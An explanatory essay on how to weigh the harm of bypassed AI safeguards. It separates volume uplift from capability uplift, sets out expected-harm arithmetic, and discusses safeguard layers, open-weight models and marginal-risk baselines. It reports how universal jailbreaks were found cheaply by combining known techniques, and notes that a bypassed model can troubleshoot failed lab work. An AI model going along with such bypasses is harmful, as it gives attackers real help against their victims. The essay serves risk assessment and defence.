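# Volume uplift and capability uplift in judging the harm of bypassed AI safeguards

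## What safeguards do and what a bypass can change

Companies that sell access to general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, try to keep people from using those models to do harm. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits such use. A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of getting output that the developer meant the safeguards to block. Researchers, hobbyists and people with malicious intentions are constantly looking for bypasses. Each time someone finds one, developers and governments have to judge how much more harm people can now do.

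Specialists call the help a model gives an attacker "uplift". A bypassed safeguard can increase harm through volume uplift, which lets attackers do more of what they could already do, or through capability uplift, which lets them succeed at something they couldn't do before. Much of the disagreement over AI misuse seems to come from people who have only one of the two in mind.

### Layers of safeguards on a hosted model

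A hosted model runs on computers controlled by its developer or a partner company. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, and the developer can step in at several points in this process.

Refusal training changes the model itself. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on ratings of its answers by people or other models, until it tends to decline requests for things like working malware. Developers also build their own attacks and train the model to withstand them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, explain that this method is weak because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model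 refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack bypass tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at that rate, an attacker who faced only refusals would have about even odds of getting through within eight tries, if each try were independent. Real tries are not independent, and attackers also face other safeguards.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that read the request, the answer or both, and step in when something looks dangerous. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that developers now run them as standard on frontier models (the most capable ones). Classifiers add delay and use computing power, so the paper's Google researchers are working on a kind that needs less computing power because it reads signals inside the model instead of text. A classifier can also trigger a fallback instead of a refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes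 a system in which a less capable Claude model answers any request to Claude Fable 5 that a classifier flags, and the user gets a notice.

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, so developers review past usage records for patterns and close accounts. OpenAI also has its model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. This monitoring misses some misuse, and Bengio and colleagues add that enforcement can catch safety researchers by accident.

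A criminal and a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own network, can type the same request. Because the text alone can't distinguish them, developers have begun to vet the people instead. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, whose first testers with full access to its cyber capabilities included the US government and companies in an existing trusted-access programme, according to Fortune (2026), though OpenAI would not name the companies.

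Each of these measures sometimes fails, so developers layer them, an approach they call defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) supports the practice because layers of flawed techniques can protect much better than any one alone. The size of the benefit must depend on whether the layers fail on different requests, since a classifier adds little if the same trick gets past both it and the model.

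### Narrow and universal bypasses

A narrow bypass unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal bypass unlocks a wide range of blocked tasks. Breadth matters because serious harm often takes several steps, as Anthropic points out in its notes on Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Someone who gets help with only one step of an intrusion still has to manage the rest alone, whereas a universal bypass may help them with every step.

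Testers define "universal" differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the word to techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful request categories. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, uses a less strict definition, under which a technique is universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in even one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattack.

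In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of widely available bypass techniques against four leading models, then 500 more combinations put together by experts. The random search found 63 universal bypasses in xAI's Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. Neither search found any in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but those models may still have some, because the team left out more powerful methods that adapt to a model's responses. By December 2025 AISI had found universal bypasses in every system it had tested, though the expert time needed to find a bypass for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

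A safeguard, then, makes misuse take more money or work, but doesn't make it impossible. Having to spend $58 deters almost nobody. Weeks of specialist work would deter a petty fraudster, though probably not a state, and an attacker put off by the safeguards on one model can look for another that is easier to bypass.

### Open-weight models

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run the model on their own machine. The developer then sees no traffic, cannot close accounts and cannot force a fix on anyone. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can undo it with further training, as Bengio and colleagues explain. Release is also irreversible. Hosting sites can remove copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy still has it.

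Attackers often don't need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers bypassed the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 98–100% of the time in every field tested.

Open-weight models are only slightly behind the best hosted ones. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the general gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If the gap holds, most of what a bypass extracts from a leading hosted model today will be available from a freely downloadable model in a year or so, unless that model's makers have kept the relevant knowledge out of its training data.

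### More attempts, or better ones

Volume uplift is an increase in the number of attackers or attempts, with the chance of success per attempt unchanged. For example, a fraudster who already writes convincing scam messages might send 1,000 a week and find one victim. With a bypassed model doing the writing, the fraudster sends 50,000 a week. The messages are no better, but if the response rate holds, fifty people a week lose money. A bypass may also increase the number of attackers by making fraud less tedious, which may draw in people who could always have done it but never bothered.

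Suppose a person without laboratory training attempts a procedure they could not have completed without the model. When a step fails, they describe what happened, and the model identifies the likely cause and suggests a correction. After several rounds, the procedure works. There is still one attacker and one project, but the chance of success has risen from near zero to a real possibility. Capability uplift is an increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the damage a success does, relative to a stated baseline of what the attacker could have done without the bypassed model. If expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success, volume uplift raises the number of attempts, and capability uplift raises the chance of success or the damage.

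*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes to measure uplift as a ratio, *U* = *HAI* / *H*, where *HAI* is how well people perform a task with the model and *H* is how well they perform it with conventional tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means the model gives no help. For a novice who could not have done the task at all without the model, *H* is zero and the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. Because performance can be measured in any unit, including items per minute, a large ratio does not by itself show whether an attacker has become more able or only quicker. For the fraudster, *U* is 50 when performance is measured in messages per week, but 1 when it is measured in victims per message.

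How much an AI output helps an attacker also depends on what the attacker already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a harmful outcome as a gate and an attacker's skills, money and equipment as a ladder towards it. A state weapons programme starts with much of the ladder built and a novice with very little, and AI can add some of the missing rungs. Basic laboratory advice might save a trained virologist an afternoon but give a novice knowledge they never had. A subtle improvement to a design is useless to a person with no laboratory but may be very useful to a team that has one. AI cannot provide some rungs to any attacker, such as the centrifuges needed to act on an explanation of uranium enrichment.

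Some bypasses yield forbidden text without changing what an attacker can do. The text may repeat a textbook, describe a procedure too vaguely to follow, or contain mistakes that only an expert would notice. In a tally of safeguard failures, such a bypass counts the same as one that helps somebody build a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues object that testing exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, which leaves open whether anybody could use it, and that testers rarely check what a motivated person could do with a web search. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a bypass whose results, by Anthropic's account, weaker models could reproduce. Such a finding may still be useful as a warning, since a gap that lets through something harmless may, with more work, let through something worse.

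### What depends on the distinction

The distinction between volume uplift and capability uplift affects which bypasses a developer should fix immediately and which can wait. Volume uplift grows with the number of people who know a technique, so an easy bypass is a problem when it is posted on a public forum. With capability uplift, one competent user can be enough to cause harm. A bypass that only one hostile team has found, and that nobody is discussing, may therefore be more urgent than the public one.

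It also affects how many honest users a developer should be willing to turn away. Much knowledge in biology and computer security is dual-use, meaning that the same answer serves good and bad ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. A classifier cannot sort such requests cleanly, so Anthropic blocks some that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. At Fable 5's launch, the margin covered almost all of biology. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request, by about 85% in the company's tests. This suggests that many of the earlier fallbacks were triggered by ordinary questions about symptoms or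 lab results. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

The fear of capability uplift can justify a filter that broad, because a single success might kill many people. It would make little sense against volume uplift. Scam messages look much like business letters, so a filter broad enough to stop every scam would also stop a lot of office work.

The two cases also require different evidence that a safeguard works. To show that it denies capability, researchers have to compare people. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. To isolate the safeguard's effect, researchers would want to run the third condition twice, once with the safeguards on and once with them bypassed. A high refusal rate can't replace this comparison, because the refused requests may be for information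 that any search engine would have provided. For volume, the useful figures are totals: how many messages went out, how long the accounts behind them lasted, and whether their owners moved to another provider.

### Two common intuitions

Much of what safeguards withhold is already online, as many people who find them irritating point out. Models learn largely from public text, and attackers had libraries and search engines before they had chatbots. They now have open-weight models too. Developers accept this reasoning in some cases. Anthropic, for example, holds that if many widely available models can find a given software flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find it and help fix it. But a person may not be able to use information just because it is online, and they can't get a web page to explain why their experiment failed. Anthropic's own assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious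 actor in biology capabilities available nowhere else. Bengio and colleagues also warn that if people judge each new model only by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond existing tools, every step can look acceptable while the total risk gradually climbs. Nor does the argument that information is already online apply to fraudsters, who never lacked information.

The argument that "scale changes everything" starts with spam, propaganda and petty fraud, which used to be limited by labour. A model that removes the labour lets people do far more damage with the skills they already have. CSIS counts a large gain in speed or scale as dangerous in its own right, even when nobody new can reach the harmful outcome. The record of incidents partly supports this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes steep growth in AI misuse, above all in cyberattacks and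 sexual imagery. However, a count of incidents cannot separate extra attempts from more skilful ones, and many of the incidents involved open-weight models, where there was little to bypass. More attempts also add harm only if each has some chance of working. A thousand novices who each have no chance of finishing a laboratory procedure will produce nothing, and no amount of propaganda persuades anyone without an audience. Fraudsters cannot count on the old response rate either, because people probably become warier as they receive more scams.

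## Expected harm as attackers, attempts, success and damage

A thousand novices with no chance of success do no harm because expected harm is a product, and one of its factors is zero. For a single type of attack, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it as

E[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* counts a year's attempts, *P* is their chance of success and *h* is the average damage per success. E[*H*], the expected harm, is the average over all the ways the year could go. Adding up the results for every type of attack gives the total. The unit of damage can differ between fields: Anterola and colleagues count dollars for cyberattacks and casualties for biological ones.

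*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits *N* into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. Fifty attackers who try twenty times each give the same *N* as one attacker who tries 1,000 times. Publicity for a bypass raises the first number by bringing in new attackers, while automation raises the second by letting each attacker try more often.

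Murray and colleagues measure volume uplift as the ratio of *N* with AI to *N* without it, and "efficacy uplift" as the same ratio for *P*. They also describe "target uplift", the ability to attack larger, richer and better-defended victims, but give no formula for it. Both efficacy uplift and target uplift are forms of capability uplift, but target uplift is awkward to measure because a richer victim raises *h* while better defences lower *P*. Suppose a gang switches from small firms, where 10% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $50,000, to large firms, where 2% succeed and each success costs $1m. The gang succeeds less often, but the expected harm of each attempt rises from $5,000 to $20,000.

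The split between *N* and *P* also depends on what counts as one attempt. A criminal who sends 10,000 phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or running malicious software, has made one attempt if the unit is the campaign and 10,000 if the unit is the email. If a model lets the criminal send 100,000, the gain is pure volume when counted by email, but a better chance of catching somebody, or more damage when the campaign works, when counted by campaign. Expected harm is the same either way, so two studies can label the same improvement differently even if their estimates of its harm match. Murray and colleagues faced this problem with criminals who steal and sell passwords. They counted each target as a separate attack and treated the steps that serve a whole campaign, such as researching the victims' industry, as always successful.

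### Splitting an increase in harm

Suppose attackers attempt a crime 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. With a bypassed model, they make 3,000 attempts a year and 3% succeed. The damage per success stays the same.

| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $1m |
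| More attempts only | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | $3m |
| Better attempts only | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | $1.5m |
| Both | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | $4.5m |

Harm has risen by $3.5m. Volume alone adds $2m of this and success alone adds $0.5m. The other $1m comes from their interaction and requires both changes. The 2,000 extra attempts also have the extra percentage point of success, which produces 20 more victims.

The interaction matters when estimating a safeguard's value. A safeguard that removed only the extra attempts would cut harm from $4.5m to $1.5m, saving $3m. One that removed only the improvement in success rate would save $1.5m. These savings add up to $4.5m, more than the whole $3.5m increase, because both include the same $1m. A developer who tests safeguards one at a time and adds up the results may therefore overstate their combined effect.

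Murray and colleagues avoid double counting by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors. They apply it to the logarithm of harm, which turns multiplication into addition and leaves no interaction between the factors. In the example, volume accounts for log 3 / log 4.5, or 73%, of the increase, and success accounts for the other 27%. These shares are useful for comparing types of attack but are a poor guide to savings. Volume's 73% share of the $3.5m increase is about $2.6m, whereas removing the extra attempts would save $3m.

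The calculation so far leaves out safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the model, and suggest that later work could multiply by the chance of getting such access. If attackers who fail to get it go back to their old methods, that chance should multiply only the increase in harm. With safeguards that leave attackers a 40% chance of access, expected harm in the example is $1m plus 40% of $3.5m, or $2.4m. A bypass that anyone could use would add $2.1m, raising it to $4.5m. This treats every attacker as equally likely to get through. The people most able to defeat a safeguard are probably those who need the model's help least, in which case a weak safeguard prevents more harm than the calculation suggests.

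Anterola and colleagues use a similar multiplier, set at 1 for a model that anyone can use over the internet. It is lower for a model restricted to vetted users, and can be higher than 1 for an open-weight model.

### Attacks with many steps

An intruder who wants to hold a company's files to ransom has to get into the network, move between machines, find the valuable data and lock it. Murray and colleagues break such attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods grouped under 14 objectives. If the attack needs every step, its chance of success is the product

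*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the chance of completing a step once all the earlier ones have succeeded.

The chance of completing every step of an attack shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. An attacker with an even chance at each of ten steps completes all ten about once in 1,000 tries. If the chance at each step rises by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.7, the attacker succeeds about once in 35 tries, which is almost 29 times as often.

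This calculation gives a reason to worry more about universal bypasses than narrow ones. A universal bypass that gave modest help with all ten steps would multiply the attacker's chance of success by 29, while a narrow bypass that made one step certain would only double it.

The same arithmetic also means that if one step of an attack has a 1% chance of success and the model can't help with it, the whole attack can't succeed more than 1% of the time, however good the attacker becomes at everything else. Anterola and colleagues apply this reasoning to biological weapons, where AI helps most with planning and reading, while obtaining, stabilising and spreading an agent still take physical work and hands-on skill. They expect this protection to weaken as laboratories automate.

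A bottleneck also protects less if attackers can get around it. If an intruder has a 30% chance of getting in by phishing and a 20% chance through a software flaw, and has time to try both, the overall chance is 44%, assuming the two are independent (1 minus the chance that both fail, 0.7 × 0.8). Murray and colleagues separately treat the case where the attacker can try only one route, since the chance of success is then only that of the chosen route. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model with only one route for a step that has several will understate the danger.

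The product is exact only if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Otherwise the error can be enormous. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and half of all attackers are experts who succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half are beginners who succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate per step is 0.5, and multiplying ten of these averages gives about one success in 1,000. But experts complete all ten steps 35% of the time, so the true rate for the two groups together is about 17%. The estimate is too low because it applies the average for all attackers to later steps, when nearly everyone who reaches even the fifth step is an expert.

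*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Modellers have a practical reason to assume independence, because ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be correlated and there is little data on any of them. One partial remedy is to estimate each step separately for attackers of a given skill, as Anterola and colleagues propose for biology.

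Real attackers can also retry a failed step. If each of the ten even-odds steps allows one independent second try, the chance of passing each step rises to 0.75 and the attack works about once in 18 times. A step can partly succeed, as when an intruder gets in but leaves traces that make later steps harder. Defenders also adapt, but most of these models, as Jackson and colleagues note, describe one likely attack against one fixed defence.

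### How skill adds attackers

Capability uplift can increase the volume of attacks when an attack requires a minimum level of skill. If skill is normally distributed and a model raises everyone's skill by one standard deviation, the increase in the number of people able to carry out the attack depends on how rare the required skill already was.

If an attack requires skill four standard deviations above the average, about 32 people in a million can carry it out. After the gain, about 1,350 can, 43 times as many. If an attack requires skill only one standard deviation above the average, the number roughly triples, from about 159,000 in a million to 500,000. The same help has a much larger proportional effect on attacks that hardly anyone could carry out before.

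In absolute numbers the order is reversed. About 341,000 more people per million become capable of the easier attack, and about 1,300 more become capable of the harder one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that increases in risk should be stated in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. But if capable people are equally likely to attack and to succeed in both cases, the harder attack adds more expected harm once it does more than about 260 times as much damage as the easier one. An epidemic would easily do that much more damage than the theft of a bank balance.

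The factor of 43 depends heavily on its assumptions, however. Few people are four standard deviations above any average, so a small departure from the bell curve at that distance would change the count greatly. A model may also raise people to a certain level instead of by a certain amount. If it could make anyone as good as a competent graduate, it would lift many people above a low threshold but nobody above a very high one. Being able to attack also doesn't make a person want to. If the people who want to cause mass casualties mostly have very little skill, a gain of one standard deviation may leave all of them below the threshold.

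In records of attacks, this sort of uplift can look like volume uplift. Each new attacker has gained a capability, since their chance of success has gone from about zero to a real chance. But if they succeed as often as established attackers do, the records will show only more attacks with the same success rate. In the formula, the gain raises *P* if *N* includes everyone who would try, and raises *N* if *N* includes only those who could succeed.

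Murray and colleagues point out that higher success rates may also attract people who could have attacked all along, because less of their effort would be wasted. If nobody attempts an attack today, as in their example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero. The modeller then can't calculate a ratio and has to estimate how many people would try without a baseline figure to work from.

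### How repetition replaces skill

An attacker who can't improve can still try again. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 5%, a single attempt will probably fail. Fourteen attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and 60 give about a 95% chance. Reaching 95% generally takes about 3/*p* attempts. The attacker with even odds at each of ten steps would need about 3,000 attempts, and the one with a 0.7 chance at each step about 105. A model that lets attackers make attempts with almost no money or effort could therefore give a clumsy attacker much the same chance of success as a skilled one, if failed attempts do the attacker little harm.

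Sixty attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, produce three successes on average. For fraud, that means three victims, each with a separate loss. But if all 60 attempts are aimed at stealing the same secret file, the second and third thefts add little harm. Multiplying the damage by three would then overstate the harm, and it is better to multiply it by the 95% chance of at least one success.

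This calculation assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is often untrue. Suppose the 5% success rate arises because one company in twenty has left a flaw unrepaired, and the attack always works on those companies. An attacker who tries 60 companies chosen at random has a 95% chance of getting into at least one, but an attacker who tries one randomly chosen company 60 times has only a 5% chance, because if the first attempt fails, so will the rest.

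Defenders can make later attempts less likely to work. A company may change its passwords after a few suspicious logins, and a bank that has seen a scam can warn its other customers. Attackers can also run out of money or be arrested, which limits the number of attempts most when each one needs materials or a physical presence. But attackers also learn from their failures, especially with a model's help, and the formula then understates the expected harm.

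Attackers who use the same model can succeed or fail together, even if they have never met. If 500 attackers follow instructions containing the same subtle mistake, all 500 may fail, and if the mistake is corrected, many may succeed at about the same time. Counting them as 500 independent attempts would overestimate the chance of at least one success and overlook the possibility of many at once.

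Skill and repetition are even harder to distinguish when AI runs the attack itself. Anterola and colleagues note that the number of attacks may then depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack.

### Equal averages, unequal harms

One kind of misuse might cause 10,000 losses of $100,000 each in a year, while another might have a 1% chance each year of causing a single loss of $100bn. Expected harm is $1bn a year in both cases. If the small losses are independent, for example because each of a million firms has a 1% chance of suffering one, their yearly total will almost always be within $30m of $1bn. The other misuse causes no loss in an average of 99 years out of 100, and a $100bn loss in the remaining one.

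Volume uplift and capability uplift can each increase either the many small losses or the risk of the rare huge one. A fraudster who becomes more convincing gains capability but still causes small losses. If twice as many groups attempt the catastrophic attack, with no improvement in skill, the chance of catastrophe rises from 1% to about 2%, just as it would if the same groups became twice as likely to succeed.

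Murray and colleagues acknowledge that averages are a weak point of their method. Damage per attack probably has a fat tail, so rare, extreme events contribute a large part of the average, and experts find it hard to allow for such events when asked for a typical figure. They suggest modelling the extremes separately. Decision-makers may also prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount, which the general method in Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, can estimate. The chance of losing more than $10bn in a year is practically zero for one of the two kinds of misuse above and 1% for the other.

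Another reason to treat equal averages differently is that some harm cannot be undone. A bank can refund a stolen sum and a company can often restore its files from a copy, but nobody can bring back the dead or recall a pathogen that is spreading. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a wider margin of safety for more severe and irreversible harms. Small losses can be irreversible too. A fraud that empties a pensioner's account may ruin the rest of their life, and that harm counts for little in an average measured in dollars.

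High volume can also make each success more damaging by using up the capacity to respond. Suppose the specialists who deal with the attacks in the earlier example can handle 20 victims at a time. Each victim they reach promptly loses $50,000, while each one who has to wait loses $200,000. If all the attacks come at once, the original 20 successes still cost $1m, but 90 successes cost $15m instead of $4.5m because 70 victims have to wait. *h* has more than tripled even though the attackers have become no better at causing damage. The same number of attacks spread over a year might never create a queue.

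When harm comes as thousands of small losses, the first few hundred can alert banks, police and developers, who may prevent many of the rest. Researchers can also use recorded losses to correct their estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that if a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage and yearly losses hardly change, its makers have good reason to review it. With a catastrophe, the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself. Twenty years without one would be 82% likely if the yearly risk were 1%, and 98% likely if it were 0.1%, so such a period would do little to show which figure was right.

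Jackson and colleagues regard this as a basic difficulty for the field. The events that matter most haven't happened, and near misses that might be studied instead are poorly documented. Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm. Such data should help where small events share causes with large ones. For example, a failed attempt to grow a pathogen, if discovered, could reveal which steps still stop people, which can't be learned from a year of fraud statistics.

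### Thresholds built on expected harm

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies and regulators decide in advance how much risk they will accept, stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. Such a risk threshold might cap how much a new model may raise the expected yearly damage from cybercrime. A capability threshold instead calls for extra safeguards once a model can perform a certain task. A common unit of harm would let a company see whether it was spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one.

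A single expected value is the simplest form of risk threshold, but regulators of other industries more often use several pairs of likelihood and severity, at least for deaths. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where the permitted probability of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths. The yearly limit is one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, one in 10 million for 100 deaths, and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. An accident ten times as deadly must therefore be a hundred times as rare. A limit on expected deaths alone would require it to be only ten times as rare, so the Dutch rule builds in an aversion to large disasters.

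Estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of proposals from 2025, recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. That standard is hard to meet when the estimate comes from multiplying uncertain numbers. If an evaluator underestimates the chance of success at each step of a ten-step attack by 20%, the estimate for the whole attack will be too low by a factor of about nine. Volume may be even harder to estimate. The nine cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success.

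Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily steer the total. This would work only if every assessor knew to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded. Otherwise the assessors would repeat the mistake of averaging experts with beginners, and the total would be too low even if everyone were honest. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

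## Baselines in risk assessment, company thresholds and law

Many capability thresholds depend on how much a model helps an attacker, which can't be quantified without specifying what the attacker would have used instead. For example, if a person without laboratory training has a 12% chance of completing a dangerous procedure with a bypassed model, the uplift depends on their chance of completing it with the alternative.

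| Alternative | Chance of success | Uplift as a ratio | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks from 2021 | 2% | 6 | 10 |
| The same model with its safeguards working | 4% | 3 | 8 |
| The best open-weight model | 8% | 1.5 | 4 |

Depending on the baseline, a developer could truthfully report that the bypass made success six times as likely or only one and a half times as likely. If this person can and would run the open-weight model, 4 percentage points is the best measure of what the bypass adds, because they would use that model if the hosted one refused. Testing the hosted model with and without its safeguards would give 8 points, which overstates the harm.

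Volume uplift must also be measured against a baseline. The fraudster who went from 1,000 messages a week to 50,000 gained a factor of 50 over typing by hand. But if a free open-weight model writes scam messages just as well, the fraudster gains nothing by bypassing a more capable model's safeguards. Older models can already write a convincing email, so a comparison with existing AI will often show no volume uplift but some capability uplift. The choice of baseline therefore partly determines which kind of uplift an evaluator finds.

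### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how to use a baseline when judging AI misuse. It defined the marginal risk of open-weight models, which some policymakers wanted to restrict, as the extra risk from misuse beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. Its six-step method draws on threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how.

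Spear-phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive email for a specific victim, is one example. The analyst first describes the attackers, their resources and their methods, since a lone criminal and a state agency work differently. The second and third steps are to establish how much spear-phishing happens without open-weight models and what already limits it, such as spam filters and criminal law. The fourth step is to look for evidence that the models add to the harm. The fifth is to consider how easily defenders could respond, perhaps using the same models, and the last is to set out the uncertainties and assumptions.

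Because the method considers existing defences, it does not favour capability uplift. Kapoor and colleagues warn, for instance, that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse may overwhelm the police who investigate such material. The volume of images could do this even if they are no worse than earlier ones. By contrast, a model that repeats biology from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, they found the risk analysis incomplete in six. The seven studies covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, spear-phishing, voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. An incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but these studies could not by themselves show either that open-weight models had increased the risk to society or that the models were safe. The same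 year, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* that models were changing too fast to tell whether open weights brought more marginal risks or more marginal benefits. Models have become far more capable since then, so the six-step method is more useful today than either conclusion.

Kapoor and colleagues also caution against assuming that a hosted model is safer. If people can bypass a hosted model's safeguards for a few dollars, releasing the weights of an equally capable model may add little risk. The hosted model's developer can likewise dismiss a bypass by arguing that an open-weight model would give the same help. Each company can then use the other's product as its baseline, which leaves neither with a reason to improve.

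### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), which introduced these terms, reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline applied. The paper's main concern is that post-AI baselines can hide the gradual rise in total risk that Bengio and colleagues warn about.

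Suppose a company may release any model that raises expected harm by no more than 25% over the models already available. Attackers using existing models cause $100m of harm a year, and each new release raises the figure by 20%. After ten releases, the yearly harm is

$100m × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $619m

or about six times what it was at the start. Every release has complied with the rule. The tenth adds about $103m by itself, more than the entire harm at the beginning, but it is still only a 20% increase. If the rule had instead forbidden anything above twice the original harm, the fourth release would have broken it, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

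If the ten releases came from five companies that released two models each, no company's own models would have raised the harm by more than 44%, and none would feel responsible for the sixfold increase. A single careless company can also raise the baseline for all the others.

A pre-AI baseline avoids this problem but becomes harder to use as time passes. Evaluators can hardly recruit people who have never used AI, and search engines now show AI-written answers, so a control group with "only the internet" may still get help from a model. A pre-AI baseline can also lead a company to overestimate the benefit of a fix. In the example, attackers already have an 8% chance of success with a downloadable model, so fixing a bypass in a hosted one lowers their chance from 12% to 8%, not to the 2% they had in 2021. A company that used the 2021 baseline would credit the fix with preventing 10 percentage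 points of success instead of 4.

A government that wants to know how dangerous AI has become overall therefore needs a pre-AI baseline, while a developer deciding how urgently to fix a bypass needs a post-AI one. The 2025 paper recommends that developers state which baseline they are using, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest because no single developer controls the total risk. The bypass severity scale that followed the dispute over Fable 5 also has a baseline that moves as other tools improve, so it can't track total risk.

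### The argument that the information is already public

People who dismiss a bypass because "you can find that online" are informally using the internet as a baseline. For example, Kapoor and colleagues point out that open-weight models can supply accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. Whether that makes the model harmless depends on what the attacker was missing.

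Some attackers need only a fact, such as a working method for exploiting a known software flaw. If that method is already on a public website, a model that repeats it saves the attacker a search. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, places help "equivalent to publicly available resources" in the lowest of three tiers of cyber risk. That low ranking is sound for attackers who need only a fact.

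The argument from public information is weaker when the attacker has to select from what is public. Suppose a procedure involves eight choices, each with three published options, only one of which suits the equipment at hand. All the right options are public, but a person who chooses at random has one chance in 6,561 (3⁸) of getting all eight right. An experienced scientist would rule out most of the wrong ones immediately, and a model that could do the same would greatly increase a novice's chance of success without revealing any new facts. A good textbook also selects, so the argument is stronger where somebody has already written a clear guide than where the material is scattered across papers that contradict one another.

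Combining facts is a separate difficulty. A reader could find one paper that describes a technique and another that describes the material they want to use it on, and still not know how to adapt the technique to the material because no published source explains it.

Public information helps least when an experiment fails. The person running it could ask on a forum or hire a consultant, but a human expert may wonder what the project is for, refuse to help or call the police. A model whose safeguards have been bypassed can suggest why the experiment failed without doing any of those things.

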